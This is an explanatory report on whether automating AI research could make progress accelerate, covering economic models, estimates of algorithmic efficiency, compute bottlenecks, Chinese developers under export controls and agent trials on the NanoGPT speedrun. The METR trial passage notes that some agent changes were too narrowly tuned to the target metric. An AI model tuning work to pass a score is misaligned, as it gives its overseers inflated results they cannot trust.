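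Fixed training compute could impose another limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing unless T also rises. Researchers who could not expand their training runs might look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale, which they have had less reason to do while compute was growing.

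### Revenue that pays for chips

Hardware can also grow, because better AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and the chips make further improvements possible. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the software loop, so acceleration requires the combined strength of the two loops to exceed 1. On the 9% estimate, the software loop contributes about 0.56. The economic loop would supply the remaining 0.44 if each point on the index raised the budget for training chips by about 7%.

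Cunningham and colleagues have no good estimate of this effect. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors pay for most of their spending, based on what they expect AI to earn later. The effect on the wider economy seems small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

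*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models the economy as a network in which research in one industry raises the productivity of research in others. For example, AI makes software research more productive and helps engineers design better chips. Growth becomes explosive if these links and the reinvestment of higher output together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite in less than six years.

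*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by the same four economists (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues), explains the reinvestment. Growth is explosive when every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive when that share reaches only 13%. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods and services, because ideas in hardware have run out more slowly than in other fields.

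The 13% figure depends on assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, which rules out hard bottlenecks. If the elasticity were lower, the tasks that only humans can do would increasingly hold back the rest, and growth would gradually slow unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach explosive growth.

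An economic loop would keep progress accelerating only if improvements in AI made the stock of chips grow faster and faster. Ordinary growth in the stock, such as investors doubling it every year whatever AI could do, would make progress faster but wouldn't by itself make it keep accelerating.

### Efficiency and capability

The models so far treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research a chip produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

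Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks. With Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, even unlimited efficiency would make research only about six times as productive, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. The gains from capability are also limited if efficiency stays the same. A company with 100 human researchers and enough chips for the work of 200 more can't get more than 300 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks AI learns to do, because it would be spreading the same chips over more tasks.

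In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, an elasticity below 1 implies a permanent ceiling because the scarce input never grows. In Tadepalli's model, the scarce input is human labour on the remaining tasks, and the ceiling rises as AI takes over those tasks. An explosion is therefore possible even though tasks are complements and humans always have some left to do. But his model leaves out experimental compute, so it doesn't address the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu study.

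Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software. He calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still have to do. The weak point is the assumption that real research tasks follow the same distribution as 96 test tasks.

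Tadepalli then divides the growth of each part, capability and efficiency, by the growth of research inputs, so that an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. The return is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45–2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of 200,000 simulations that draw their inputs from the ranges in the literature. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on how he chose the ranges, and the data are mostly historical.

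The more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The central estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency return depends on what counts as a research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. With the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues use for staff and compute combined, the return would be 0.84, and progress would slow.

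### What the models can settle

Researchers can use the models to correct mistakes of logic. Fully automating AI research doesn't cause an explosion if the return to research is too low, and in Tadepalli's model an explosion can happen without full automation. A company with an elasticity below 1 would never reach an explosion, but it could still do research 30 times as fast as today.

But small changes to the inputs reverse the models' answer. The models also can't show how long an elasticity measured today will hold once automated researchers outnumber human ones a thousand to one. Even after a threshold is crossed, what follows could take months or decades.

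Better measurements would help, but the choice of question matters. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If compute and labour have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 implies 33% more progress from twice the researchers, and an elasticity of 2 implies 46%. Few managers could estimate their progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about a hundred times as many researchers would distinguish the theories much better, but no manager has experience of such an increase.

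## The record of past progress and research spending

Since the mid-2010s, AI companies have decided every year how much to spend on chips and how much on people, and outsiders can estimate how fast their models improved. This record is evidence of how much each input contributes, but the contributions are hard to separate because the inputs have nearly always grown together and nobody can directly observe the quality of a company's algorithms.

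### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Outsiders can see how a model scores on tests and often estimate its training compute. Researchers find the contribution of algorithms by calculating how much the extra compute should have raised the scores and attributing the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technological progress, as the economic growth that extra workers and machines don't account for.

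A modest error in the estimated effect of compute can cause a large error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a 2023 model scores 50 after 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training and a 2025 model scores 70 after 10<sup>25</sup>. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, compute explains half of the gain. The other 10 points are equivalent to another tenfold increase in compute, so algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. But if ten times the compute adds 15 points, algorithms account for only 5 points, and efficiency rose just 1.5-fold a year.

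The alternative is to pick a score and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. This requires several models with similar scores and known training compute, which are rare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies the compute needed falls 240-million-fold per year.

Most published estimates are less extreme. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues put the gain at threefold a year for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside another threefold estimate, based on prices, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of tenfold for the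 whole training process, including the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, but said his estimate might change from day to day.

Other definitions give figures well above or below this range. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the model that needs the least training compute to match each score already reached. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and model size fixed.

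| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, at fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The whole training process | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier model | 60-fold | – |

The most direct check compares models trained with similar amounts of compute, so the effect of compute doesn't have to be separated out. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much as training GPT-3, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

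The statistical estimates have further weaknesses. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given time, an assumption he now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's figure. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which looks like algorithmic progress even when it doesn't make a model more useful.

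### Compute hidden in the remainder

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should use its training compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, even though their designs are recognisably similar. Epoch AI thinks much of the efficiency gain comes from better training data, and some from algorithms that help more at larger scale, so larger training runs alone would have raised measured efficiency.

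Better data can take a lot of compute to produce. One common method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Similarly, if a company runs a large model for weeks to write training examples and then trains a better model on them, the usual method counts the improvement as algorithmic progress.

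The remainder therefore doesn't measure only what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware, because some of it reflects compute that the company used before the final run began.

### Inputs that grew together

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models has been growing fivefold a year. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* puts staff growth at 1.7-fold a year for OpenAI and threefold for Anthropic.

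A simplified history shows why this makes the causes so hard to separate. Suppose a company's staff doubles every year, its experimental compute quadruples and its algorithmic efficiency triples. One economist believes only staff matters, and that efficiency is proportional to staff raised to the power 1.58. Another believes only compute matters, and that efficiency is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.79. Both formulas fit every year of the history. But if the company's staff now grows a hundredfold while its compute stays the same, the first economist expects efficiency to rise more than a thousandfold and the second expects no gain.

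To settle the argument, economists need a case where something pushed a company towards either computation or researchers and away from the other. More years of the same growth wouldn't provide one. The change in prices might have, because computation got much cheaper relative to researchers. Export controls might have too, by limiting how many chips Chinese developers could buy.

### A regression on four companies

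Whitfill and Wu used prices. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the equation

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The constant can differ between companies, and σ measures how strongly a company's mix of compute and staff responds to their relative price.

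The data required a lot of guesswork. The two economists took headcounts from PitchBook, a market-data company, and these include staff who do no research. They took some of the wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. If a company released no major model in a year, they reused its training compute figure from the year before.

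With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then added training compute to the regression, which changed the input from raw compute to the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

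They repeated the estimates with different samples and methods. The numbers in brackets are standard errors that allow for uncertainty in the data.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
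| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for the experiments column, but the estimate in the other column is 0.89, which is below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. In Davidson's formula, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still let research become roughly 300 times as fast. Within two standard errors of that estimate, the limit ranges from less than four times as fast to no limit. How one calculates the price of a chip-hour therefore affects whether even the optimistic version of the regression permits an explosion.

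### One dataset, two answers

The opposite results come from a single fact about the period: computation got cheaper, but the experiments got bigger.

Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while a company's staff and wages stay the same, and its research compute and largest training run both grow fourfold. Measured in FLOP, compute per researcher quadruples when the price halves, so σ is 2.

If we count experiments instead, σ is 0, because the company still runs the same number of tests per researcher even though each test costs twice as much as before. A test at a fixed fraction of the largest run now needs four times as many FLOP, at half the price per FLOP.

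Both versions use the same company accounts but make different assumptions about how large a useful experiment has to be. The raw-compute version is closer to the truth if small tests remain informative as models grow, and the experiments version is closer if tests have to grow with the models.

Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were correct. But this test is weaker than it looks, because they had no yearly figures for research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year. When they then added training compute to the equation, they were adding most of the quantity it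 was supposed to explain. That is probably much of the reason the equation explains 98% of the variation.

### Has the ratio of research to training compute been constant?

If the true ratio was always 9:1 instead of 1:3, every research compute figure in the dataset is too small by a factor of 27. That doesn't matter, because multiplying every year by the same number leaves the growth rates unchanged, and the constant in the regression absorbs the difference. Permanent differences between companies don't matter either, because each company has its own constant.

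A ratio that changes over time is a much more serious problem. In the example above, research compute and the largest training run both grew fourfold. The table varies only the growth in research compute.

| True growth in research compute | σ with raw compute | Experiments per researcher | σ with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | Half as many | 1 |
| 4-fold | 2 | The same | 0 |
| 8-fold | 3 | Twice as many | −1 |

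Assuming a constant ratio gives the middle row, whatever really happened. If companies ran fewer near-frontier experiments as these got more expensive, experiments and researchers are more substitutable than the regression implies. If they ran more, the model itself has a problem, because a higher price alone wouldn't lead a company to buy more. Either experiments also became more useful, or companies had some other reason to run more of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that a changing ratio could make both estimates wrong, and the experiments estimate badly wrong.

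The 1:3 figure itself is doubtful. Press reports on OpenAI's finances in 2024 gave $3 billion for "training" and $1 billion for "research", but nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two. OpenAI also spread the research cost over several years, and the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI therefore combined the categories, put the total at about $5 billion and separately estimated what OpenAI paid for the final training runs of the models it released. These came to about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the total. This estimate also involves some guesses. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for three to five and a half months.

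Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
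| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

None of the companies is close to a 1:3 ratio. Their figures are in dollars rather than FLOP, and chips are idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so the ratio in FLOP is probably less extreme. But idle time alone is unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference.

All three figures cover a single year, so they can't show whether the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024. At MiniMax, one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of spending on final runs, and without the Hailuo models the company's ratio would drop from 22.6% to about 12%. If one product can make that much difference, a company's ratio probably varies from year to year, and the regression has only 27 company-years to average out the changes.

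Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. This seems right, because the regression shows that the size of a useful experiment is the crucial unknown but can't measure that size.

### What companies think they lack

Spending can also indicate how much companies think each input contributes, because a company that minimises costs spends on each input in proportion to how much 1% more of it would add. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes on researchers' pay. If the rest goes on compute, 1% more compute is worth about twice as much to these companies as 1% more staff.

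In 2024 OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final training runs by giving up about a ninth of its other R&D compute. It apparently didn't think this worthwhile, so it seems to have valued that other compute at least as highly at the margin. This fits the view that research is limited by compute for experiments. But the other compute was also used to generate training data and train models that OpenAI never released, and nobody has published how much went to testing ideas.

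Anthropic has acted on its belief in compute by spending heavily on it. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $6.8 billion, or about 70%, went to compute for research, training and customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing includes plans to spend up to that amount.

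These sums show that Anthropic wants far more chips, but not that its researchers are short of them. About 40% of its compute spending in 2025 went on running models, mostly for customers, and a company with fast-growing sales would need more chips even if its researchers had all they could use.

A more basic limitation is that budget shares only describe the effect of adding the next 1% of compute or staff. A company that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute could have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 or 2, and we couldn't tell which from the share alone. Companies can also be wrong about what they need, though competition gives them a strong reason to find out.

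### Laboratories with fewer chips

American export controls restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China. This helps show whether compute is a bottleneck, because some developers have fewer chips than they would otherwise buy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the difference at around tenfold for many Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

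The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1. It came out only months after OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and came close to o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1.

Some arithmetic makes this less surprising, though many people took it as proof that clever researchers can do without chips. If leading developers increase their training compute fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency rises three- to tenfold, their effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. A developer with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the compute would then be seven to ten months behind. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, so the shortage of training compute alone could explain the whole gap.

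That leaves out the effect of computing power on research. A company with a tenth of the chips can also run far fewer experiments, and if experiments are the bottleneck, its algorithms should improve more slowly. If they improved twofold a year while the leader's improved threefold, the company would fall behind by a further factor of 1.5 every year. As of April 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had not fallen far behind, and guessed that the gaps in capability and total compute had both stayed roughly constant. Tang Jie of Z.ai, however, said that the capability gap might be widening.

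So either research needs fewer large experiments than the bottleneck argument assumes, or Chinese developers got the results of other companies' experiments without running them. There is good evidence that they got at least some of those results.

One way to make up for a shortage of compute is to train on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude, and says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges. At perhaps 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) each, that would be over 100 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass the reasoning of its R1 model on to smaller models. Those smaller models still fell short of R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that the method can make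 up for a several-fold shortage of compute, though probably not a tenfold one.

Knowing what works also helps. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months from little more than an outline of the design. Their system scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used roughly half the compute. DeepSeek likewise knew from OpenAI's o1 that training a model to reason would work, while OpenAI had to discover that and presumably paid for the experiments that failed.

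Copying hasn't replaced experiments, however. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs. Denain and Wu expected companies that learn from the leaders to need less exploration and so devote a larger share of compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and two companies are too few to test it.

The comparison has other problems:

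- DeepSeek is famous because it did well. Anyone who judges the effect of scarce chips from DeepSeek alone ignores the developers who had as few and achieved less.
- Money is scarce as well as chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so many of them would buy less compute even without export controls.
- Nobody knows exactly how much compute they have, because they also rent chips through cloud services and some get smuggled ones.
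- The staff differ. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The companies with the most chips can therefore also hire many of the best people, which makes it hard to say why transformer-based language models and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI.

An AI company that automates its research on a fixed stock of chips might do worse than the Chinese developers have if it already leads the field, because it would have no stronger model to train on and nobody else's successes to copy. But it could also do better, because it would have a vast number of automated researchers, which the Chinese developers did not.

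The Chinese record may be better evidence of the research that scarce chips encourage. DeepSeek developed a way for models to keep less information in memory while they write, and a cheaper method of training them by trial and error. Companies with plenty of chips had less reason to look for such savings. Trying an untested idea in a training run ten times larger also costs ten times as much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems improving themselves on fixed hardware might make similar savings. If they did, estimates of how much progress is possible without more compute would be too low if they were based on companies whose compute kept growing.

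## Experiments on small training runs and automated research

How much a fixed stock of chips would hold back automated researchers depends largely on whether small training runs show what works in large models. Researchers could run about a thousand small tests with the compute needed to train one model a thousand times larger, so if small tests were reliable, they would rarely run short of compute for experiments.

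### Improvements that need scale

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) sorted past improvements to language models by whether they help at every size. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, already helped the small networks of 2016. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, did little for the small models researchers first tried it on in 2019, but became important as models grew. Josephson's team also trained a 165-million-parameter model and found that three improvements that help at every size cut the compute it needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to improvements that need scale, mainly the transformer. This estimate comes mostly from the literature, because a test at one size can't show how a benefit changes with size.

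In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran tests at several sizes to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. The components included the formula each artificial neuron applies, the method for tracking word order, the normalisation method, and the rule that adjusts the parameters during training.

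Most of these changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (the leading earlier design, which reads text one word at a time), they made training 7.9 times as efficient at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only some of their parameters for each word, the total gain was about 76-fold.

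They found much of the missing gain when they compared designs across sizes. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. But when they compared the modern transformer with one that lacked the later improvements, the gap stayed about the same at every size.

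Extending these trends to the compute developers used in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data for a factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain. The table combines these figures with Gundlach's later estimate for 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

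| Training compute | Efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | about 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 155-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

At the smallest of these scales, researchers gained less from algorithms than from cheaper chips, which improved about 32-fold in ten years, but algorithms mattered far more at the largest scale. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue without new ideas. Ever larger transformers of the same design gain about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. That progress would end when the training runs stopped growing.

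Researchers once drew a wrong rule from small experiments about how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers later traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. The two rules work about equally well at the scales tested in 2020, and the difference appears only at larger scales.

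However, Gundlach and colleagues also rely on small tests. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion, about 14,000 times as many. The two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain if the difference between the trends is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multiples are uncertain. If the extrapolation is right, a researcher could have found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale by comparing several small models, without a large training run.

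That is easier in hindsight, because they already knew which design had won. Even so, they had to tune the training settings for each size, and they warn that better settings might change the trends, especially for LSTMs, whose behaviour at different sizes few people have studied. A laboratory with a hundred new designs would have to repeat this tuning for each one. It might also discard a design that starts out worse and overtakes the others only at a size the laboratory never tested.

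### Algorithms designed for growing compute

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing, so these results may not mean that good algorithms inherently need scale. If so, an AI system improving itself on fixed chips could look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments with LSTMs and transformers can't show which explanation is right, because they test only algorithms that people found while compute was growing.

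### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to such a test, because contestants have been improving training at a fixed small scale since May 2024. They try to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible, always on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and can change the model's design and the training method. By April 2026 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two.

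METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used Claude Code to sort the first 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Techniques copied from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total 31-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing techniques a factor of 3.0, and inventions made in the contest a factor of 1.6. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with existing research. But from January 2025, when most contributions were original, to April 2026, contestants cut the time by 57%, roughly a twofold speed-up per year.

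This gives some support to the view that researchers can keep finding improvements at a fixed scale if they look for them. METR estimates that all the records together took only about 1,650 hours of work, less than a year for one full-time researcher, not counting the outside research they drew on.

At least one of the inventions also works in much larger models. Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that first appeared in the third record, was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Gundlach found that the contest's improvements gave similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly larger in the small models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has warned that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. Successes like Muon show that a small test can lead to a valuable idea, but a company also needs to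 know which of the other records won't help in large models.

Two of the most successful contestants told METR that they had each used about $3,000–4,000 of compute across all their records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, including about 20 hours of exploration before one record that improved the time by 0.7%. But compute is unlikely to be a bottleneck when a full training run takes two minutes.

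Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. One agent, Station, found that the program had not been applying one of its settings for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but found them similar to a random selection of recent human contributions. Four successes are too few to compare agents with people, especially since nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed or how much compute they used.

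### What the money buys

*Expenditure horizon* (METR, July 2026) proposes comparing agents and human researchers by cost. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make training 1% faster. It based this estimate on interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. For agents, it counted the cost of running both the model and its experiments. An agent that spends $3,300 therefore has to make training about 1.3% faster to match what people would achieve for the same money.

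METR tested six models, giving each up to $10,000 and 32 chips over five days. The models started from the contest's record 78, which took about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a final speed-up of about 1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and a final speed-up of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's would have been acceptable, because some changes were too narrowly tuned to the target.

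These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If 1% of human progress costs $1,000, both models' horizons fall below $200. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $9,400 for GPT-5.5 and $14,400 for Opus 4.8.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which could suggest that compute was holding the agents back, but METR thinks its setup encouraged them to run too many tests. It thinks a cheaper setup probably wouldn't lead to a much larger speed-up. The agents found a few easy improvements and then very little. Running the same agent a second time wouldn't double the gain if it could find only the same kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that spending more on inference for research agents currently has quickly diminishing returns. METR noticed informally that giving agents 32 chips instead of eight reduced their waiting time and let them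 get through their thinking about twice as fast.

### Better agents on the same chips

Newer models did much better on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, ran two agents for two weeks in May 2026. According to its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents did about 10,000 training runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

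In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect then gave 18 models eight chips per run and no internet access. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry at the time needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

The number of experiments explains little of this difference, because the ranking barely changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. The weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad result, or mistook a bug in their own code for a flaw in the idea. The stronger ones repeated experiments that had borderline results and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together.

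This suggests that better AI researchers could partly make up for a lack of experiments at a company with a fixed number of chips, but it doesn't show by how much. Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in its first 24 hours, then took more than seven additional days to close the same amount again. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The results also vary a lot by chance, and the ranking uses each model's best run.

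### A fifty-fold gain and a 1% gain

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

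This is a far larger gain than the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 achieved in the speedrun, mainly because the starting programs were so different. In the speedrun, people had already found 78 improvements before the agents started. Each 1% gained by people cost about $200 in the first 18 records and about $2,500 later. Anthropic notes that its own result depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that it doesn't mean real training becomes 52 times as fast. The useful result of Anthropic's test is the increase from 3 to 52. Every model got the same task, so the increase shows that the models became much better at this kind of work.

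A 1% gain can be worth more if it applies to a large training run. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had reduced the training time of its Gemini models by 1% by speeding up a frequently used calculation. A 1% reduction would save $1 million on a run that costs $100 million. Testing such an improvement also takes little compute, because it shouldn't change what the model can do.

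Changes to what a model learns are harder to carry over. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 total hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

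### When testing is expensive

All these tasks have a score that an agent can check quickly. This helps agents in several ways, most obviously by making mistakes cheap. At the 2024 rental price Gundlach quotes, $3.44 an hour for each H100, an 86-second speedrun costs about 65 cents. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program in METR's test, and running each once would cost around $425. If each test cost $1 million, the same search would cost $650 million.

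Cheap tests also make it easier to recognise a real improvement, because they can be repeated many times. Training times and accuracy vary by chance from run to run, so METR tested every claimed improvement more than 40 times before accepting it. A company that can afford only one large run can't tell whether a 1% gain came from the new algorithm or from luck. According to METR, finding out how well a new pretraining method works in a leading model may cost millions of dollars in compute.

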